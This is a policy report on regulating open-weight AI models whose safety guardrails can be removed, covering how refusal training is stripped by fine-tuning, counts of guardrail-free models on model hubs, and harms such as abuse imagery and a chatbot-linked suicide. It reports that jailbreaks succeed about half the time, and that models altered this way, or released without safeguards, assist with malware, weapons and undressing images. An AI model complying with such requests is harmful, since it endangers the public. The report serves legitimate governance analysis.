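# Regulating open-source AI models whose safety guardrails can be removed

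## What is an open-weight model, and why can its guardrails be removed?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and change. Its developer has usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a weapon or malicious software. People who download the model can undo that training and publish the altered version, which others can then use without repeating the work.

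Policymakers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some want stricter rules for open-weight models than for others, such as more testing before release. Others want looser rules, such as exemptions from reporting duties, because open models spread the benefits of AI to people who can't afford to train one. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, sets out both positions without choosing between them. It adds that it is unclear who should be responsible for harm once somebody has modified a model.

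### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that calculates with them. During training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model can predict text, and therefore produce it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens the weights to billions or trillions of dials. Most of what the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the file has the model.

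Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, costs a tiny fraction of that. Most people outside the large companies who build with AI at this level therefore take a model that someone else paid to train and adapt it, for example to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. The original developer is whoever first trained the model, and a modifier is anyone who later changes it. Many modifiers are independent developers, meaning individuals or small groups without a large company's backing.

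Original developers and people who modify their models mostly publish on the same model hubs, which are websites where people upload and download models. The largest is Hugging Face, which held more than three million public models at the end of November 2026 by its own count, as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

### Open weights and open source

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, is a current example of an open-weight model. At first, people could use it only through Moonshot's apps and its API, which lets other software send requests to the model on the company's servers. In early November 2026, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, weights), of which about 104 billion are active at any one time. It is far too large for a home computer,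 but anyone who downloads it can rent the hardware from a cloud company.

News reports commonly call open-weight models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses the term for Kimi K3.1 Pro and explains that, in AI, it mainly means open weights. In software, the term has a stricter meaning: anyone may use, study, change and share a program, and has what they need to do so. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, argues that weights alone are not enough because people also need the code and information about the training data. Few models described as open source meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none provides the information about its data that the definition requires.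 Meta's Llama models also fail to meet the definition because their licence restricts what people may do with them.

Models that meet the stricter definition, or nearly meet it, tend to be small and to come from research institutes. On 30 November 2026 the American institute Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five language models for researchers. The weights came with the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 snapshots of the models at intermediate stages of training, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. The largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A year earlier, Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced a bigger family and promised the same openness about the whole training process. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, the Olmo releases carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which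 lets anyone use, change and redistribute them with few conditions.

The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters less for removing guardrails than the debate over the label might suggest. Training data and code help researchers find out why a model behaves as it does, but someone who only wants to remove its refusals needs neither. A restrictive licence may give the original developer grounds to complain afterwards, but it does not technically prevent the change.

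### Guardrails in the weights and guardrails around the model

Guardrails are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) separates guardrails that developers apply during training from those they add when they build the model into a product. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes nearly the same distinction, between defences inside the model and defences outside it.

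Some guardrails are outside the model. When someone uses a chatbot on a company's servers, one filter may check the request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also watch an account for patterns of misuse and ban its owner. None of these safeguards is in the weights, so they don't apply to a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home. Some original developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but the downloader decides whether to switch it on, and the UK AI Security Institute says that people can "trivially" disable guardrails of this sort.

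The institute still thinks these guardrails are worth publishing because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users, and give people who build products something ready to install. The last benefit matters because guardrails can also be lost through carelessness. An independent developer might put a downloaded model into an app and neglect to add a filter, perhaps without knowing that the company's own version had one. The app would then have fewer guardrails than the company's version, even though the developer hadn't attacked anything.

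The guardrails in the weights come with the file, so they are harder to lose just by leaving something out. Developers commonly create them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer that got good ratings. Developers also attack their own models with requests designed to draw out harmful answers, then train the models to refuse those requests.

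Both techniques change how the model responds but do much less to what it learned earlier from the text. Bengio and colleagues describe them, in the November update, as ways to make a model resist misuse even when it has dangerous knowledge. A model that refuses to explain how a toxin works may well still contain the explanation. To get it, a modifier only has to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, which takes much less work than the training that put the knowledge there.

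Removing a model's refusals cannot give it knowledge it never had, so a weak model stays weak. OpenAI relied on this point when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, reporting that they stayed below its threshold for high capability even after it fine-tuned them for harmful tasks. Developers can also try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less harmful knowledge for anyone to uncover. But fine-tuning on suitable data can make a model better at a harmful task than it was on release, and the original developer will miss this if it tests only the published version.

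### How easily people remove them

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judge that guardrails are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed models, whose weights the owner keeps private. According to their November 2025 update, researchers developed "unlearning" techniques to suppress harmful knowledge even after later changes to the weights, but other researchers reversed them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. The UK AI Security Institute reports that training methods meant to resist tampering can be undone in minutes with dozens of examples.

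Those figures are for protections that researchers had deliberately hardened, so there is little reason to expect ordinary refusal training to last longer. Removing protections also takes very little effort compared with training a model. Even the largest Olmicro model, which is tiny by current standards, took about a week to train on 128 specialised processors and used more than five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text.

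In May 2026, the *Financial Times* and the AI safety group Alice removed the guardrails from two well-known models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers used software that was already public and needed only minutes, according to *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026). The models then responded to prompts about creating a biological weapon and building malware to steal credit card data, and they wrote stories about child sexual abuse.

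The test is good evidence of how much effort it takes to remove guardrails, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the result is. It covered two models that were no longer new, Meta's Llama 3.3 (released in December 2024) and Google's Gemma 3 (March 2025). Curry does not say whether the answer about a biological weapon was accurate, or whether it went beyond what a search engine would find. For the stories, accuracy is irrelevant because the text itself is the harmful product.

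Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that many users will have neither the ability nor the wish to remove a model's guardrails, and that the worry is about highly motivated people. That reduces the risk only somewhat, because one skilled person can do the work for everyone else. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, points out that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with the guardrails deliberately removed, so someone who wants such a model can download one.

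Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed models. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report put the lag at less than a year. Mozilla put it at about four months in September, and Hugging Face's own report, according to 凤凰网, put it at two to five months on some benchmarks. Within half a year, an open-weight model may well be able to do whatever a closed model can do today, and its users will be able to remove its guardrails.

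### What the original developer gives up on release

An original developer cannot recall published weights the way a carmaker can recall a faulty car. Hugging Face or GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, who will not look elsewhere. But people who have already saved copies still have them and can upload the model again somewhere else. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability a week after release is therefore too late to withdraw the model. This is the main reason so much of the debate is about what should happen before publication.

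The original developer also cannot see what people do with the copies. When a model runs on a company's servers, every request passes through machines the company controls. A downloaded model runs wherever the user chooses, with no connection to the developer. Many users value this because a hospital or law firm, for example, can keep sensitive records on its own computers. But it also means that no central log of misuse exists for a regulator to request from the developer. Researchers are working on partial substitutes, such as putting identifying patterns into the weights and inferring whether one model descends from another. These methods could help an investigator who already has a suspicious model, but someone who makes the effort can get around them, and they don't show what people do on private machines.

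Repairs run into the same difficulty. When the owner of a closed model fixes a weakness, every user gets the fix immediately. The original developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it, so products built on the old one keep its flaws until the people who built them choose to replace it. The most the developer can do, as the UK AI Security Institute suggests, is withdraw the old version and offer a safer replacement good enough that people switch voluntarily. That might work for careless users, but someone who removed the guardrails on purpose has no reason to install a version that restores them.

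### Closed models fail too, but their owners can respond

Closed models' guardrails can also be bypassed. Users have talked both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT into answering requests they were meant to refuse. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues describes a project that invited the public to attack AI models with specially written inputs and collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. According to developers' own figures for major models, attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time.

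Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer supplies data and the company trains a private version of its closed model on it. The 2026 report gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. These closed models share part of the open-weight problem, because further training can weaken refusals no matter whose computers it runs on. Fine-tuning for a narrow purpose could also change a model's behaviour more broadly than the customer intended. The November update describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

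Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the owner of a closed model can inspect the data a customer submits for fine-tuning and test the result before giving the customer access. It can also apply its filters to the fine-tuned version. If it later notices misuse, it can close the account, and if the fault is general, it can correct the model for all users at once. An owner may do these things badly or not at all, but a regulator can order it to do them, and the order would have an effect.

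All of this depends on the weights staying private. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone who stole a closed model's weights could strip its guardrails just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can, and would probably have a more capable model. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case.

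## Who modifies these models, and what harm has followed?

Most people who modify open-weight models do so to shrink a model so that it runs on a laptop, train it for a language or profession that the original developer neglected, or merge two models into one, rather than to remove guardrails. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a mix of individuals, academics, start-ups and multinationals, including some people who want a more dangerous model. It describes most of this work as valuable, because original developers lack the time and specialist knowledge to adapt a model to every use.

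According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. Many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of older ones. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's report, puts the number derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family, at 151,448, with about 180 to 210 more appearing every day. A regulator that wanted to inspect every modified model would have to review about 200 new ones a day from Qwen alone.

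Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. But the 200 most popular models account for almost half of all downloads. About half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads, so many modifiers publish models that hardly anyone uses.

### Counting the models without guardrails

The figure of about 7,000 models with their guardrails deliberately removed comes from Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, he invited the audience to search Hugging Face for two words common in the names of such models and see how many came up. The figure is not based on a study. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) links to searches for the same words and more cautiously gives the number as "thousands".

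A search like this only finds models whose makers label them, and the total depends on the search terms. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, gives a later count, from May 2026, of over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. This count leaves out models altered in other ways, so it doesn't show a fall from Casper's 7,000.

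In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) made a more systematic count with a longer list of labels, and found 8,608 language models on 1,303 Hugging Face accounts by September 2025. Some labels, such as "roleplay", include models whose makers may not have changed their refusals. Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the models, which complied with 80% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for a handful of unmodified models. This is good evidence that removing guardrails works, but Sokhansanj chose the 20 partly because they looked modified, so the test doesn't show how many of the 8,608 lack guardrails.

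*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher number, 11,598, based on tracing which models were built from which and what data people had trained them on. But the count covers any language model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any. The paper's most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without moderation.

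The 8,608 modified models Sokhansanj identified made up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of one popular Qwen model. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model to several machines.

Most downloads come from a few accounts. Sokhansanj found that five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads and twenty for 85.8%. The largest hosted 1,593 of the models and appears to belong to one person. Several of the biggest accounts specialise in converting models, often other people's, into formats that run on home computers. The person who removes a model's guardrails may therefore not know the person who distributes it widely, and a rule aimed at one could miss the other.

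### Deliberate removal, careless modification and careless deployment

Some people who deliberately remove guardrails want pornography or help with a crime, while others object to the guardrails themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing them, told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would entrench their power. Modified models also have professional uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said that police may use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks.

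Careless modification is harder to detect. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Qi and others, who fine-tuned models on harmless, commonly used datasets and found that this made the models less safe. It happened with both open-weight models and closed ones fine-tuned through the owner's service. A developer who trains a model on legal contracts could therefore weaken its refusals without showing it a harmful example. The developer would have little reason to notice, because testing how well the model handles contracts won't show how it responds to questions about explosives.

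Nobody knows how many models have lost guardrails this way. Their makers don't know it has happened, so they don't label the models, and keyword searches can't find them. So many people fine-tune models for ordinary purposes that these models may well outnumber the deliberately altered ones, but this is a guess. How much the refusals weaken also matters, and probably varies a lot from model to model.

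Careless deployment may not involve changing the weights at all. A developer may build an app on a model that had few guardrails to begin with, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, without adding any. A rule that applies only to people who modify models would miss this developer, although the public ends up with the same product as if someone had removed the guardrails.

### GPT-4chan and the Chai app

Two early cases involve GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released in 2021 without training it to refuse requests.

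In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from a notoriously racist board on the forum 4chan. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board without identifying them as bot-written. He also put the model on Hugging Face, which restricted access and then blocked downloads. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning the deployment.

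Kilcher explained in a video how he had used a modified open model to write the posts, so their origin is not in doubt. It is much less clear that they did lasting damage, since the board was already full of similar material. The model had no guardrails to remove, and Kilcher instead added a harmful tendency to it. A rule that covered only "removing safeguards" would therefore not apply to what he did.

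In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties, a father of two, had killed himself after six weeks of intense conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on the companion app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change, and according to messages his widow showed the newspaper, Eliza had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. She said he would still be alive without the chatbot.

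Chai's developers built the chatbot by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI. One of the company's founders told *Vice* that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai's own work had made it more emotional and engaging, so the company accepted responsibility for how the chatbot behaved. The evidence, which consists of the widow's account and the messages, makes it plausible that the conversations contributed to the man's death, but can't show whether he would have lived without them. The developers had tuned an unguarded model to keep people talking and offered it to the public with inadequate protection for users in crisis. As with GPT-4chan, they had not removed any refusal training.

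### Harms documented in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of harm from modified models concerns sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In the 2025 talk, Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, as saying that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where they are unlikely to be moderated or detected.

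In this case, modifying models is clearly part of how people cause the harm, even if investigators can't name the model behind each picture. The picture is itself illegal and harmful, so nobody has to prove a long chain of events between the model's output and a victim. Sokhansanj left image generators out of the count and Lin and colleagues studied only language models, so their totals exclude the area where the evidence of harm is strongest.

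*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes sexual deepfakes of real people. AI Forensics audited apps that people run on Hugging Face's site and set up some of its own to see what users would ask for. It found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of cases and minors in 6.7%. Only 3% of the audited apps showed any sign of checking the images they produced.

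The investigators also gave nine models behind leading image-editing apps a picture of an invented person and asked them, without any trickery, to undress the subject. Seven complied. This shows that open models readily produce such images and that many people want them. It doesn't show that anyone had modified the models, which may have behaved the same way when their original developers released them. If so, the main failure was careless deployment.

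The evidence about text models mostly shows what is available and what people intend to do with it. Lin and colleagues found 52 web apps, and another 229 on GitHub, that ran on language models without guardrails. The apps offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and, in some cases, help with hacking. NPR reported that somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an unrestricted model to research an attack on a building in the United States. It also reported that a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls was pointed to Weidmann's program. NPR doesn't describe an attack or a victim in either case, and the chat-room claim could be a boast.

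### How much risk do open models add?

A person who gets dangerous instructions from a modified model might have found them with a search engine or gotten a closed chatbot to provide them. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence with the guardrails still in place. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues for measuring marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies already allow.

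Under Kapoor and colleagues' framework, an analyst should first name the threat, then establish how serious it was before open models and how well existing defences dealt with it. The analyst should then present evidence that open models make the threat worse, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams. They found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. They also argued that many disputes arose because researchers were answering different parts of the question.

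A study that shows a model can describe a pathogen, without comparing its answers with what a search engine offers, has not shown that the model makes an attack more likely. Advocates of restrictions ought to be able to answer this objection. But failing to demonstrate a risk does not show that it is small, and Kapoor and colleagues claimed a low marginal risk only in some cases, such as the automated discovery of software flaws. Their definition also covers only intentional misuse. Chai's developers did not intend anyone to die, and a start-up can weaken a model's refusals by accident. The framework leaves out these harms, which a rule for careless developers would try to prevent.

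A year later, Williams and colleagues looked for verified cases in which modification had caused concrete harm and called them "surprisingly scarce". Such harm may be rare, but they also suggest two other reasons. It is difficult to prove that a particular modification led to a particular injury, and journalists tend to report what somebody did with an AI system, not which model it used or whether anyone had modified it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that attacks are hard to trace to a particular open-weight model.

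The scarcity of documented cases is weak evidence about everyday harms such as fraud and harassment, because few victims would ever learn which model the offender used. It is somewhat stronger evidence about catastrophes. If somebody had used a modified model to carry out a deadly biological attack, investigators would have searched the attacker's computers and probably found the model. Most of the documented harm from modified models so far seems to have come from sexual abuse imagery, and the larger dangers remain predictions.

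Those predictions depend on how capable open models become. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months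 before it. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also notes that the networks lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

Price also matters, because a cheaper model allows more attempts for the same money. One long attack run cost roughly $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, but that model performed worse. Guardrails did little to slow the testers.

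AISI may have slightly overstated the gap, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. The estimate could also be too low, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would match them. A later joint test with the American government's AI testing centre suggests that open models had not yet caught up with those jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

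As the gap between open and closed models narrows, measuring marginal risk against a search engine becomes less reassuring, because a search engine can't carry out the steps of an attack. Defenders also have less time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without guardrails. Four of the researchers who worked with Kapoor, including Bommasani, later joined Casper and colleagues in warning that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds.

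Still, hobbyists usually modify smaller models than those near the frontier. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about eight billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, whereas the largest open models may need rented cloud hardware. Small models without guardrails can do harm, especially with sexual content or a vulnerable user, but AISI's figures provide little evidence about them. If GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 will help with hacking as released, an attacker doesn't need anyone to modify them. For cyberattacks, then, the original developer's choices may matter more than any changes an independent developer makes later.

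### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases cover most of this conduct, and they make it possible to check what a proposed rule would do in practice.

- An anonymous hobbyist removes the guardrails from a popular model and publishes the copy on a model hub. The hobbyist earns nothing from it, knows exactly what the change does and could live in any country. Sokhansanj found that even the owners of very popular accounts can be hard to identify.

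- A start-up fine-tunes an open model on its customers' documents and sells access to the result. The fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, but the start-up tests only whether the product does its job. It has a name, an address and income, so a regulator could find it easily. It has no idea that anything is wrong.

- A university team weakens a model's guardrails for research and publishes the weights so that others can check its work. Kapoor and colleagues mention one such need: researchers who simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech, had to use a model without safety filters. The team explains what it did and why, but once the weights are public it has no more control over them than the hobbyist has.

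- A foreign laboratory trains a highly capable model and releases the weights with weak guardrails. It is an original developer, and it may have broken no law where it is based. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 in roughly these terms, as a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and argues that an American ban on open models would leave the rest of the world using them.

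## Why do rules written for large companies miss independent developers?

Recent AI safety laws mostly regulate companies that are rich, easy to find and in control of their own models. An independent developer who changes a model is usually none of these. Part of the gap is deliberate, because lawmakers wanted to spare small firms the cost of compliance. The rest exists because the laws' duties and penalties only work on an organisation with money, an address and a product it can switch off.

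*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by the American lawyer Matthew Scherer, named four features of AI development that would make it hard to regulate before harm occurs. Development can be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, because people in many places can take part. It can also be discrete, meaning that people build separate components without coordinating, and opaque, because outsiders can't easily tell how the result works.

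Ten years later, this describes modifying models much better than training them. Training a leading model takes huge data centres, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms doing it at five to ten. Modifying one can take minutes, and thousands of people do it. Scherer's point about separate components has held up best. One company may train a model, a stranger remove its refusals, someone else convert it to run on laptops, and a start-up build an app on it, without any contact between them. The point about opacity has held up only partly. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but users can't tell from the weights what a modifier did to them, and they have to test the model to find out whether the refusals still work.

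### Size thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sorts developers by computing power and then by revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

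Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments for the public. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large frontier developers, so the state couldn't use them to fine a smaller one that broke the law by never filing a report.

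The New York State Legislature's amended text of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses almost the same definitions as California's law. The original act was tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill keeps the $500 million revenue threshold and adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

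California's legislators knowingly limited what SB 53 covers. In its opening findings, they mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and concede that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The compute threshold alone excludes nearly everything on a model hub. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded it, though analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Even very large open models may fall below it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. At that rate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 104 billion active parameters, would need some 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly thirty times what Ai2 used for its largest Olmicro model. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, so this estimate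 is rough.

SB 53 and RAISE also set a high threshold for harm. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sexual deepfakes and the death of the Belgian man who used the Chai app would not qualify, regardless of who made the model.

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. Its strictest duties, including yearly assessments of systemic risk and independent audits, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under this law, someone who uploads a model to a hub is only a user of a platform. The hub itself is a platform, but a small one that specialised in models without guardrails could stay far below 45 million users and would then have only the lighter duties, such as acting on notices about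 illegal content.

Revenue and audience are poor measures of how dangerous a model is. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written while the bill was before the legislature, argues that a model is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. It also points out that about 9,100 American companies have sales above $500 million, many of them banks, retailers or hospital systems. Revenue is a better measure of who can afford to comply.

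### Does a modifier inherit the original model's compute?

SB 53 does not make clear whether a company becomes a frontier developer when it fine-tunes an open model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if the fine-tuning uses only a tiny fraction of that amount.

The definition of a frontier model counts the compute for "the original training run" as well as for later fine-tuning. By that wording, the fine-tuned version is a frontier model too, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the threshold as cumulative. But the definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute to do so.

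Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the statute "seems to say" that a fine-tuner must count the base model's compute. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, so it might technically become a regulated AI developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. *Out of Control* argues the opposite, that people who fine-tune someone else's model have no duties because they did not use the compute themselves. A reader objected in the comments, citing the sentence about the original training run.

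Out of Control's reading fits the text better. If the original compute counted toward every modifier's total, the condition about what the person "has used" would be redundant, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet it. But the condition also refers to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run, so a court could reasonably disagree.

Curl sees problems with both readings. If compute is cumulative, a modifier may be unable to tell whether the law applies, because original developers don't always disclose how much they used, as Alibaba didn't for Qwen. If compute is not cumulative, companies such as Cursor and Character.AI could offer products with near-frontier abilities, built on open models, with little oversight. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a similar loophole because the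 small model can come close to the larger one's abilities with far less compute.

As a compromise, Curl proposes counting the compute cumulatively but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. Curl urges California's Department of Technology to adopt this approach, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

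The answer matters a great deal to a company like Airbnb but very little to a hobbyist. Under the cumulative reading, a hobbyist who altered a large enough model would have to publish a short report and disclose critical incidents, but would face no civil penalty for failing to do either. Under the narrower reading, the hobbyist would have no obligations.

An explicit rule for modifiers would not necessarily reach the hobbyist either. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly a third of the compute for a new frontier model, and the EU also uses a one-third test for modifiers. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute.

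### Duties that assume control

Much AI regulation requires companies to do things after they release a model, such as watch for misuse, report incidents and withdraw the model if it is faulty. These duties suit a company that runs its model on its own servers. A hobbyist who has published a model's weights can delete the upload but not the copies other people have downloaded.

Lawmakers have generally dealt with this difficulty by limiting developers' duties. A version of SB 1047 on LegiPlex would have made developers report safety incidents involving altered copies of their models only if those copies were in their "custody, control, or possession". This is fair to the original developer, who can't report incidents it doesn't know about, but it means that nobody has to report an incident involving a copy on a stranger's computer.

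SB 53 has similar gaps. Large developers must explain how they secure "unreleased" weights against theft and tampering, but this requirement doesn't cover weights they have published. The law's list of critical safety incidents includes "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. Most open licences authorise modification, so a death caused by a modified open model might not count under that heading.

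Frontier developers must also publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a model. *Out of Control* raises the concern that this could make the original developer responsible for changes made by strangers, who may be anonymous. That reading seems unlikely, because the duty applies to a developer that deploys the new version itself. But if the original developer doesn't have to report a stranger's changes, and the stranger is too small for the law to cover, no one has to report them.

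Some independent developers can control how their models are used. A start-up that fine-tunes a model on its customers' documents runs the finished product on servers it owns or rents, so it could test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, add a filter, watch for misuse and correct a fault for all its customers at once. It escapes these duties only because it is small.

### Finding the publisher

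A regulator has to know who someone is before it can fine or warn them. From January 2027, large frontier developers in New York must file their business names, the addresses of their main and New York offices, their major owners and three contact people. The state could find most of this information about OpenAI or Google without a filing. It has no such information about the owner of the Hugging Face account with 1,593 models that Sokhansanj found.

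A court can order a model hub to hand over its records on an account, but those may contain only a disposable email address. The investigation could take months, while other users keep uploading copies, and the account holder may have only redistributed the model. The effort might be worthwhile for a model that has contributed to a death, but no regulator could do it for thousands of models.

Anonymity is mostly a problem with hobbyists, so a rule could reach start-ups and university teams without solving it.

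### Little money and little chance of inspection

A penalty deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100, and a developer without assets could not pay the fine. There is little direct research on whether people who modify AI models think about legal consequences, but researchers have studied a similar group.

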